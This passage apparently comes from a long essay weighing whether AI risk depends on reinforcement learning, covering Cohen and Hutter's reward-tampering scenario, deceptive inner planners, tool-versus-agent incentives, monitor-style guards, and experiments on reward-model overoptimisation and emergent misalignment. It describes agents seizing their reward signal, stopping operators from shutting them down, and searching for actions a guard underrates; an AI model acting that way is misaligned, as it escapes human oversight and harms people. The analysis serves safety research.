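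Bostrom had already described how good behaviour could end without any earlier pretence. In his example, an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by behaving in ways that please him, but later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would work better. Tests of the earlier version would have found no deception, because there was none. A language model would probably know from the start that its sponsor didn't want electrodes. Whether it would leave his brain alone depends on whether training had made that knowledge part of its goal, and its good behaviour while it had no alternative is only weak evidence that training had done so.

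## The objection that only some kinds of training are dangerous

Bostrom's electrode story depends on an AI that aims at its sponsor's happiness for years to come and switches methods when it finds a better one. A critic can answer that most ways of training a machine would never produce such an AI.

The strongest version of the objection starts from the claim that a system has reason to gather resources and prevent a shutdown only if it plans far ahead towards some result in the world. RL on long tasks produces planners of this kind because it rewards whatever gets the result. Imitation produces systems that do what a person would do next, and most people don't try to take over the world. So if RL will not produce superintelligence, any superintelligence that is built will probably not plan in this way, and most of the danger disappears.

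This is a better argument than Loosemore's, because someone can accept it without dismissing the standard scenarios as silly. The AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter hold a similar view, although they also think a sufficiently advanced RL agent would probably wipe out humanity.

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne make the case against RL agents in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They start by assuming that the builders have a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. This gives the builders a large advantage, because they don't have to define human welfare and risk leaving something out, as the hospital's managers did. The builders point a camera at the box, software reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts with no model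 of the world, so it has to learn from experience what raises the number.

After a while, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has recorded. Its reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number the camera records. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the box is further from the agent's own computation than the camera is. More data of the same kind can't show which model is right, but the agent's best plan depends on it. The agent should improve the world if the distal model is right and control what the camera records if the proximal model is right.

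The agent could test which model is correct with a simple experiment. As Cohen and Hutter explain in The Conversation, it could put a piece of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The software reads the number on the paper, so the agent receives 1, which rules out the distal model.

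Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives the proximal model a 10% chance. It can earn 0.8 per step by honestly improving the world, or 1 per step by controlling the camera if the proximal model is true, and the experiment costs five steps without reward. With N steps to go, the expected gain from experimenting is:

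0.1 × (1 − 0.8) × (N − 5) − 5 × 0.8 = 0.02(N − 5) − 4

The experiment is worth running if the agent has more than 205 steps left. The agent gains about 20,000 with a million steps left and loses 3.9 with ten. If it gave the proximal model only a one-in-a-billion chance, the experiment would not be worth running even with a million steps left.

An agent that has run the experiment gets the most reward by keeping a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Taping a card over the lens would work only until somebody noticed and switched the agent off. To make the reward last, the agent has to stop the operators from interfering, and then protect against asteroids and cosmic rays. Cohen says that the agent would take further precautions even to raise its chance of permanent full reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, because its objective includes no penalty for the effort. Every precaution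 uses energy that people need for things like growing food, so people will starve if the agent can outcompete them for that energy.

The podcast's hosts asked why such a clever agent wouldn't edit its own code or memory to give itself a perfect score. Cohen answered that people would shut it down the next day, so it would have to deal with them anyway. Editing its own code could also break its ability to plan, and would not raise the number the camera records.

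One host suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards didn't count. But the builders would need some signal for this, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "the number the camera sees when nobody has pressed the button", which is slightly more complicated but still fits all the data. Cohen thought builders might be able to add enough complications to make an agent ignore the proximal model, and he wanted people to study this.

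### Which assumptions concern RL

The conclusion rests on six assumptions. Cohen defends each in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and mentions designs or settings in which most of them would fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does | A narrow task that never requires it | Any planner that has to learn about the world |
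| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of finding things out, and acts on the result | An agent designed to be pessimistic | Any planner facing uncertainty |
| 3. It has no strong bias against the proximal model | A program whose whole world is a chessboard | Systems that learn their goal from a signal |
| 4. Testing the two models is cheap | An agent that looks only a few steps ahead, or has stopped learning | Systems that learn their goal from a signal |
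| 5. If nobody can show in theory that a feat is impossible, an agent with enough options can probably do it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator | Any capable agent |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one if winning is possible | An agent that isn't that advanced | Any capable agent |

Whether the third assumption holds depends on the setting. For a program trained only on chess positions, "I get a reward when I win" is far simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game and stores the result." It is also hard to see how the program could test the difference through its chess moves. But an agent that runs a business already has to understand cameras, computers and offices, so the proximal model adds little to what it knows.

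Four of the six assumptions would apply to any powerful planner, however it was trained. RL matters to the third and fourth, because RL agents learn what to aim at from a signal they could seize. Cohen thinks the same trouble would arise if an agent learned its goal by watching which actions a person chose, since it could interfere with what it watched. The third and fourth assumptions don't cover Minsky's conjecture-proving machine, which had no reward channel to capture but was still dangerous. Without RL, then, the scenario of the box and the fortress may not arise, but a planner with a badly chosen goal would still have reason to seek resources.

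### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Turner would reject the story about the camera even for many systems that developers do train with RL. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he dismisses as "nonsense" Bostrom's claim that RL typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. He argues that reward need not become the system's goal, which is also why he disowned the way people use his power-seeking theorems. He also claimed, in 2024, that nobody had ever used RL to train an artificial system that intentionally sought to maximise its reward.

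Turner disputes the usual reading of a popular example from OpenAI, in which an RL system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. People cite this as an early example of an AI seizing its reward channel. Turner replies that the training had directly rewarded the boat for circling. An agent that tampers with its reward for the first time has never been rewarded for tampering, so it would have to come up with the idea itself. The example shows that a badly chosen reward produces bad habits, which is much less surprising.

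Cohen answers this argument by imagining a system that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what earns points and the remaining rounds earning them. He regards this as deliberately pursuing reward, and expects a system that has learned the strategy to use it elsewhere. His critics had pointed out that people learn by reinforcement without devoting their lives to dopamine. Cohen says we can learn little about RL agents from this because many human desires are innate. Most people, for example, feel attracted to others before any romantic experience has rewarded them for it. Turner grants that human brains are the best evidence he knows for reward-seeking, since people often care about something close to their own reward.

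Cohen is right that a very good all-round learner must be able to work out what earns reward, but it need not always pursue reward. A person who is good at video games looks for points during the game and then puts down the controller. Cohen's argument also needs a system that receives rewards while it works. In the podcast, he notes that people can't enter rewards while using ChatGPT, and that the developers supplied them during training. A finished model of that kind has no incoming reward to form hypotheses about. Cohen expects developers to want agents that keep learning on the job, and the story about the camera becomes much more plausible if developers get such agents.

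Turner also limits his reassurance to pretraining followed by light training on human feedback, and he excludes cases where people deliberately train an AI to be agentic and autonomous. A reader asked him about training a model for an extremely long time on rewards for outcomes, until it learned to pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency might well produce agency, perhaps of a broad kind, but he didn't think catastrophe was the default even then. Developers now use RL to train models on long tasks that use software tools. This is closer to the reader's case than to Turner's, so his essay is less reassuring about current practice than it was when he wrote it.

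### Why imitators may be safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* gives the objection its most direct support. Cohen and Hutter write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one, but a highly advanced imitator should imitate well. Anyone who predicts that such an imitator will kill everybody therefore needs a very careful argument, and Cohen and Hutter examine six such arguments.

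In half of these, a planner forms inside the imitator and takes it over. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that whatever makes these choices has accuracy as its goal. Controlling the world would help with accuracy, as it would with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that this inner planner has only seen its choices affect the calculation it belongs to. It may need to know a great deal about the Earth to predict people. But to believe that it can act on the Earth, it would have to assume a connection between its choices and the Earth that it has never observed, and a simpler model without that connection explains its experience just as well.

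Yudkowsky later put the point more simply, saying that a system that can predict a person who is planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. An imitator might work out which emails a manager would send to get some computers built, but the computers will be built only if something sends the emails. The imitator worked out the plan to predict the manager, not to change its own surroundings. It also only has to reproduce human planning, which is decent but a bit lazy and falls far short of using every available resource.

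The last of these three adapts an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about deception. In this version, the inner planner knows that it is in training, imitates people well so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its own goal after release. Training makes small changes to the neural network's numerical settings so that the recorded human action becomes more probable. Cohen and Hutter point out that the planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. "A rock could do that," they write. The changes would therefore tend to erode the planner or turn it into something more useful. The planner could not steer them, because it can only approve the output or spoil it. They admit that the argument is not conclusive, since it depends partly on how the network is built.

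In the other three arguments, the imitator draws a bad conclusion from its data. David Krueger suggested that "do this as well as possible" might be a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so the imitator might learn the wrong one. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human in the data ever took over the world just to make sure they finished a task, and that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to notice this.

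Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, wrote a story in which a language model comes to treat its own output as a tale about a superintelligence and continues it accordingly. But the model would continue the tale as a human author would, and human authors don't know how to take over the world.

Christiano's argument is the strangest of the six. He thought that a powerful predictor might take seriously the idea that its data came from distant intelligent beings, who reproduce our world's data in order to slip in a few harmful predictions at critical moments. Cohen and Hutter object that any theory containing these beings must also specify which world they are copying and where in it the data come from. The same theory without the beings is simpler. (Christiano himself called his argument only possibly correct.)

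These replies are mostly convincing, though the one about deception is the weakest. The larger difficulty is that a perfect imitation of a person is only as clever as that person, so it isn't a superintelligence. To get one, the builders would have to run the imitator much faster, run a million copies of it, or ask it to extrapolate to somebody far cleverer than anyone who has lived.

The fact that no human has taken over the world is less reassuring about all of these, because no human has had a million tireless copies of himself working at a hundred times normal speed. Several people who controlled a single country wanted more. Copies of careful and decent people might still be safe. With extrapolation, the data no longer contain the right answer, and the target is no longer to be indistinguishable from a human. Cohen and Hutter therefore make a good case that imitators won't kill us, but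 their case is weaker for a superintelligence built out of imitation.

### Superintelligence without an agent

Supporters of the objection therefore need a way to get far beyond human ability without building an agent that has its own aims.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, rather than one mind that can do everything. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection as a whole can learn to do anything people need. It can also improve itself without any agent rewriting its own code, because some services help engineers build better ones. Agents might exist in this world, but only as one class of product.

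Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis against people who worry about instrumental convergence. If the thesis is true, a very intelligent system can have a small, bounded goal, which gives it little reason to seek power. A translation system could know more about the world than any person and use that knowledge only to translate. He is right that this is possible, but it doesn't follow from the thesis that builders would stop at bounded goals.

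Drexler also considers AI systems that give advice. If developers trained an adviser to improve its clients' results, the training would reward it for manipulating them into following its suggestions. Developers could instead train it to predict how each option would turn out if the client took it, which would not reward manipulation. Drexler admits that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

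He thinks that developers can use RL to build services, and he distinguishes the process that provides rewards from the finished product, which need not seek them. He therefore separates safe systems from dangerous ones by whether they perform bounded tasks or pursue open-ended goals, and RL can be used to build either kind. This is a problem for the objection, because his services would be safe due to their bounded tasks rather than the absence of RL.

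Drexler also says his proposal makes agents easier to control but doesn't solve the problem. Services could help people build dangerous agents, and could give more power to people with bad intentions. A commenter on *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which Drexler says he takes for granted that concerns about agents are important.

The other proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They want it to consider several theories at once and to indicate when its answers are uncertain. They trust imitation less than Cohen and Hutter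 do, because people lie and protect themselves, and a good imitator would learn to do the same. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

Scientist AI could help with research and act as a guard for AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if the chance was too high. The limit would need to be very low. Suppose it was one in 10,000, and a busy agent took 1,000 actions a day that each came just under it. Even if every estimate was accurate and the risks were independent, the chance of serious harm would be about 9.5% per day.

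The guard's risk estimates would also have to be accurate for the kinds of actions the agent searches most. As with the planner and GPT-4, an agent searching for an action that passes will tend to find one whose risk the guard underestimates. A guard for a superintelligent agent would have to be extremely capable, and the 2025 paper describes a research programme towards one, not a working system.

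### Adding RL to an imitator

In practice, developers rarely stop at imitation. Cohen and Hutter distinguish imitators, which are trained to be as human-like as possible, from systems trained to be as competent as possible, so their argument no longer clearly applies once developers add RL.

Some of the safety of imitation learning might survive RL, because developers often penalise the model during RL for moving too far from its imitative starting point. Cohen thinks this penalty has some chance of keeping advanced agents safe by accident. But he expects it to become much less useful once RL can produce superhuman results, because keeping the model close enough to human behaviour to be safe would also limit its performance.

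Evidence that RL mostly brings out existing abilities gives the objection only limited support. Suppose that pretraining supplies nearly everything a superintelligence knows, and RL only makes it see long tasks through to the end. In one sense, RL would not have produced the superintelligence, but it would have supplied the persistent pursuit of results that imitators were supposed to lack. So even if RL adds little ability, it does not follow that it adds little danger. The objection avoids this problem only if the superintelligence is trained with no RL at all.

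### Why people turn tools into agents

People might turn a harmless system into an agent even without an RL stage. Karnofsky, whom Loosemore quoted on the worry about an RL system tampering, also wrote a well-known defence of what he called tool AI. He described a tool as a program that calculates which action would score best on some measure and shows the user the result, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores routes and displays the best one, and nobody worries that it will trick them into driving somewhere. Karnofsky found this encouraging because programmers could always choose the version that only displays its answer.

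In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that they will often choose the other version because it pays better. Part of his argument uses Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a process speeds up when only some of it gets faster. If a person's checks take up a share h of the original time, and AI makes everything else s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

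If a person's checks take half the time, an AI that does the rest ten times faster makes the whole process 1.8 times as fast. An AI that does the rest a thousand times faster makes it just under twice as fast. Keeping the person's checks therefore gives up more speed as the AI improves.

Gwern also describes chess tournaments in which people and programs played together in teams. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

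He adds that agents will be more intelligent as well as more profitable. A system that can choose what to study or which experiment to run will learn more than one that only receives a fixed dataset. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also always choose to just answer questions, so it should never do worse than a tool once it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

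The part of Gwern's argument about intelligence stretches the word "agent" too far. Many of his examples are networks that choose which part of an image to examine or how long to spend on a calculation, but they don't make these choices for their effects on the world. AlphaGo became superhuman without any goal outside the game. This part of the argument also relies heavily on RL, so anyone who supposes that RL is a dead end can discount much of it.

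The economic part of the argument does not need RL, since an owner can run a good predictor in a loop that carries out each step it recommends. The argument is strong for fast work such as share trading but weaker for rare, important decisions. Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. A board that makes one big decision a month loses very little by spending an afternoon on it. But much valuable work is more like trading, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that AI companies are already trying to build agents because customers want them.

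The tool might even recommend the change. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool that has to find the best plan for its owner should consider all the owner's resources, and the most effective of these may be the tool itself. Even with no hidden motive, it could then honestly advise the owner to let it run the project.

Cohen's forecast reflects the same pressure. He thinks that imitators are safe and that people could choose to build nothing else. Yet when he estimates humanity's chances, he gives at most a 3% probability that fewer than ten groups will ever run dangerously advanced long-term agents without a workable precaution. This is a personal guess, and he meant it to err on the side of optimism.

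People also disagree about whether having safe tools first would make later agents less dangerous. Drexler expects that if agents of this kind arrive, the world will already have superintelligent services to defend it. *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that agents might instead become dangerous sooner, because powerful planning tools would be ready for them to use. Both could happen, and which effect was larger would depend on who had access to the tools.

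### A more dangerous kind of RL

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who answered Silver and Sutton, agrees with the objection about current language models but disagrees about what comes next. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he says that if a chatbot seems nice, that is some evidence that it is, with caveats. Pretraining turns observed behaviour directly into the model's own behaviour. If the next letter in a text is "a", the model learns to write "a" there. It therefore picks up ordinary human decency along with the other behaviour in its training text.

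Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to be RL agents that learn mainly from their own experience, and he thinks they would learn about people differently from language models. In his example, an observer without social instincts sees a man stand in a queue and then get ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and joins only if he wants some. Most people also feel a slight pull to do what others are doing, particularly people they like, and Byrnes attributes this to innate drives. The agents he expects would have neither these drives nor the habits that a language model copies from human text. They would understand people's feelings as facts to plan around, and he expects them to be callous and to act kindly only when it benefited them.

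This prediction doesn't depend on agents seeking reward for its own sake. In the designs Byrnes has in mind, the agent learns to estimate how good a plan is and acts on that estimate, which can differ from the reward. A person who refuses an addictive drug for fear of addiction acts on such an estimate, even though the drug would be highly rewarding. An agent might likewise protect whatever it had come to value, even by changing its own reward system. Byrnes can therefore accept much of what Turner says about reward and still expect serious trouble.

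Byrnes doesn't think Silver and Sutton's plan to adjust the reward with user feedback would help, because he thinks every available combination of measurements would be dangerous. He accepts that rewards covering only a short period might be safer. But they would remove the ability to make long-term plans, which he thinks general AI will probably need.

Byrnes's confidence goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has built an agent like this, and one that started from a pretrained model might keep some human habits. His forecast also contradicts the supposition that RL will not produce superintelligence, so anyone certain of that supposition can ignore the forecast. For everyone else, it is uncomfortable because Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of safety researchers concentrate on language models, which are the less dangerous kind of system by his account and by the objection's own reasoning.

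### Where the line falls

The objection refutes the view that all routes to superintelligence are equally dangerous. The story of the box and the camera is among the most detailed arguments for catastrophe, and it does not apply to a system that only imitates people. The independence claim is that the problem of control would arise for any superintelligence, not that it would be equally hard for each, so it can still be true. If a superintelligence had no aims of its own, controlling it would largely mean preventing people from giving it aims.

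But the use of RL is a poor test of whether a system is dangerous. An RL agent that looks only a few minutes ahead has little reason to run the experiment with the paper, and a planner built from a predictor and a loop can have long-term goals without any RL. Cohen and Hutter therefore recommend that regulators restrict long-term planning agents and treat imitation learners more leniently, so that disputes about the safer systems don't delay rules for the dangerous ones.

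Rules that depend on how a model was trained would be easy to apply to a pure imitator. They would be much harder to apply to a model that developers pretrained on human text, trained with RL on long tasks, and sold to customers who run it in their own loops. To decide which rules applied, a regulator would have to know how long the tasks were, what earned the rewards, and what the customers had connected the model to.

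## What experiments show about training methods and misbehaviour

If the independence claim is right, systems should exploit proxies and pick up unwanted aims even without RL training. If Cohen and Hutter are right about imitation, this should happen mainly when developers add RL. Researchers can test both predictions on language models, though they have studied exploited proxies much more thoroughly than unwanted aims.

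### Training against an imperfect judge

The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), and its models are tiny by current standards. The paper compares RL with search that keeps the best-scoring of n answers. Both methods used scores from a reward model, a network that learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people will prefer.

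Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its labels. The answers came mostly from a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had been through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so the search half of the experiment involved no RL at any stage.

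Under both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed for a while and then fell. To describe the curves, they measured how far each method had moved the model's answers from where they started. Their distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For search, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The fitted formulas are:

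best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)

RL: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast the proxy goes wrong. Both differ between search and RL and can change with the size of the proxy. The table uses invented values: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for search, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.15 for RL.

| Distance d | Answers needed for search | Gold score, best of n | Gold score, RL |
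|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 | 1.17 |
| 10 | more than 10⁴³ | out of reach | 1.55 |
| 20 | | | 1.01 |
| 30 | | | −0.31 |

Search does best at d = α/2β, which is 2 here, and RL does best at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 10.3. When search chooses from 24 million answers, the answers it picks are no better than the model's first attempt.

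The invented numbers reflect two results from the experiment. RL had to change the model much more than search did to get the same improvement, and it reached a higher peak. But distance turned out to be a poor way to compare the methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the curves for RL and search looked much more alike. This comparison is more useful for the independence claim because it shows what happens to true quality when both methods raise the same proxy score to the same level.

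The researchers guessed the formula for search from results with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The RL formula is less certain, and they say it probably fails near a distance of zero, where its slope is infinite.

One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the proxy picked from ten answers, it chose "A sponge", which scored 0.48 on the gold model. When it picked from 100, it chose a description of a tornado whose winds were full of sharp debris. That answer had a proxy score of 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the proxy chose a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was slightly higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions vary erratically, and the smooth curves appear only in averages.

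### Why quality falls

Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus some unrelated noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Let V be the variance of the quality and E the variance of the noise, which averages zero. Then:

expected quality = average + (proxy score − average) × V/(V + E)

If V and E are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy should really be 2 points above average, and one that scores 8 points above should really be 4 points above. The real gain would be half the gain in proxy score, but choosing a higher-scoring answer would never make things worse.

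Quality falls only if the proxy's errors are larger among the unusual answers that a strong optimiser finds. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were nearly always better in the training data, the proxy may rate very long answers highly even where extra length has stopped helping. They expect such errors to cause most of the decline, and note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's incomplete-proxy model produces very similar curves.

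This explanation doesn't involve RL, and the remedies tested weren't specific to RL either. Larger proxies went wrong more slowly under both methods. More comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model exploited the proxy about as much as the 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger model gave better answers from the start and had less to gain, but the distance at which its gold score peaked and the gap between its proxy and gold scores were both almost the same. This is mildly reassuring to anyone worried that a superintelligence would exploit a proxy more, but the experiment covered only two sizes, and neither model could work out how the proxy worked.

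The experiment also tested a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which Cohen thought might keep advanced agents safe by accident. The penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance. It had about the same effect as stopping the training early, so it protected only by reducing optimisation. Gao (posting as leogao) said in the forum post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* that he was less confident in this finding than in the others, because it had changed with the training settings.

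Replacing the proxy regularly might work better. If developers collect new ratings and train a new proxy k times, the RL formula becomes d(α − β ln d + β ln k). With the invented values, a single run to a distance of 20 ends with a gold score of 1.01, while four runs of 5, each with a new proxy, end with 5.17. Gao and colleagues derived the new formula from the original without running the experiment, and assumed that each new proxy would behave like the first. The calculation supports the ordinary practice of revising a bad target, provided that people can still tell good answers from bad.

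### The same decline without RL

Search can exploit a reward model, but a critic could say that nobody will build a superintelligence by generating millions of answers and discarding nearly all of them. A training method that avoids RL is therefore a better test.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is such a method. Developers show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train the model directly on these records. DPO uses no separate reward model, and in the usual version the model doesn't generate its own answers during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far each model could move from its starting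 point. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

Quality rose and then fell with all three methods. When the models had a lot of freedom to change, they were often at their best after a quarter of the training data and got worse as they trained on the rest. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest did better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

Gao's formula for RL fitted these results well, even though no RL had taken place. But Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic curve in d had a similar error, and Gao's formula for search is a quadratic in d, so we can't tell from their data whether DPO behaves more like RL or more like search. The data do show that quality can rise and fall without RL or search.

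It may seem odd that a model can exploit a reward model that doesn't exist. Rafailov and colleagues explain that DPO gives each answer an implicit score:

implicit score = β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

(This β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point, and is unrelated to the β in Gao's formulas.) Training tries to widen the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 10%. If training reduces the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the gap has widened, so the training has met its objective. But the two answers together have lost 14 percentage points, which have gone to other answers that nobody has rated, some of which may be terrible.

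Rafailov and colleagues saw something like this in a small artificial environment they built to study the effect. All three methods shifted a substantial share of probability to sequences of choices that weren't in the training data, and the sequences in the data became less likely.

The methods also led models to rely on simple features such as the length of a summary, which weaker models relied on more. When Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training, quality still rose and then fell, and they thought the correction might have made the problem worse.

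DPO is a reasonable test of whether trial and error on reward causes the misbehaviour, because the version in this experiment involves none. It is a weaker test of whether imitation is safe, because it still optimises a model for people's preferences. DPO is a mathematical shortcut to the solution of a certain RL problem, and Christiano would count it as RL in his broadest sense. A defender of imitation can therefore accept the experiment's results and say that the misbehaviour starts when developers train a model to be preferred rather than to resemble someone.

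### How much a proxy can support

If the weakness lies in the proxy, there should be a limit to how much good any method can get out of it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their simplified model, each possible answer has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with spread σ. The developers know about quality only through M comparisons between pairs of answers. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question, and K is the largest KL divergence from the original model that the developers allow. Then:

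average gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part of the proof involving M is fairly simple. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The comparisons provide no information about the other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, a method finds the top answer among those 2pM, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution grows only like √(2 ln N).

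For example, if σ is 1 and p is 0.01, the gain from 300,000 comparisons can't exceed about 4.17, even with plenty of freedom to change. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to about 4.69. With 300,000 comparisons, letting K go above 8.7 can't help, because the ratings provide no more information, and extra optimisation can then exploit the proxy's mistakes.

The limit applies to any way of choosing answers, including RL, search and methods nobody has thought of yet. This is some of the more direct theoretical support for the claim that the problem doesn't depend on the method. But the result assumes that ratings are the only source of information about quality, and that the original model's choices are unrelated to quality. Real pretrained models already contain a good deal of information about which answers are good, so the result is better read as a limit on what ratings can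 add.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that any amount of optimisation could reach. These peaks grew in line with √(ln M), and the fit was almost equally good for best-of-n search and an idealised version of RL. With noise-free comparisons, the formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation between proxies.

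This experiment idealised RL. It took 8,192 existing answers to each question and gave more weight to those with high proxy scores, as a perfect RL algorithm with a penalty on distance would. It didn't train a model, so it leaves out anything a model might pick up from training itself.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) supports part of this picture with a more general theorem about search methods that select among a model's outputs after training, including best-of-n. As selection becomes stronger, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold, beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong, since the theorem allows for a proxy so good that stronger selection always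 increases the true reward.

### A more accurate judge can be worse

A natural response is to build better proxies. Language models can now explain their judgements before giving a verdict, and they judge much more accurately than the reward models of 2022. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether more accurate judges also provide better training signals.

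The experiment used creative writing, where no program can check the answer. A 32-billion-parameter model was trained on Reddit votes to predict which of two stories readers would like more, and its predictions matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. Its predictions then served as the gold ratings. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained to predict these ratings, some by supervised fine-tuning to give a verdict immediately and others by RL to reason first. Finally, story-writing models wrote new pairs of stories, received a verdict from one of the judges, and learned from it through an online version of DPO. This last stage is close to RL in the narrow sense because the writer learns from verdicts on its own new attempts.

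The judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size. Training raised the agreement of the 4-billion-parameter version with the gold model from 60% to about 83%. For a while, a writer that learned from this trained judge produced better stories than one that learned from the untrained judge. Its gold rating, on a scale like the one for chess players, rose to 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the other writer's was 542.

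The judges that answered immediately were less accurate but usually better teachers. A writer of the same size trained with one of them reached 961, and the immediate judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues also found that a reasoning judge from partway through its training could be a better teacher than the fully trained one.

The experiment can't establish that RL made the reasoning judges worse, because the two kinds of judge differed in how they answered as well as in how they were trained, and either difference could explain the result. The ratings also depend on a single learned model of Reddit votes. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the work with another judge, the results were inconclusive.

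Even so, the experiment matters for proposals that rely on an AI judge, including Barnett's function and the guard that Bengio and his colleagues want. A judge's accuracy on ordinary human stories poorly predicted how well it would judge the output of a model that was learning to please it.

### Bad habits that spread

None of these experiments tests whether a model has acquired unwanted aims. A model that writes worse and worse stories to please a judge isn't trying to gain power. The more relevant experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

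In the usual experiment, researchers fine-tune a finished language model on examples of computer code with security flaws, without using any reward. The model learns to write flawed code, as expected, but it also starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, which nobody trained it to do.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined this effect using more than a million model responses, varying the random starting conditions, learning rate and length of training. In one illustration, 40 steps of training on insecure code were enough to produce misaligned answers to unrelated questions. But the models learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could prevent the misalignment. Saved copies from partway through training weren't available for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but lowering its learning rate to 3% of the usual level removed 76.5% of the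 misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

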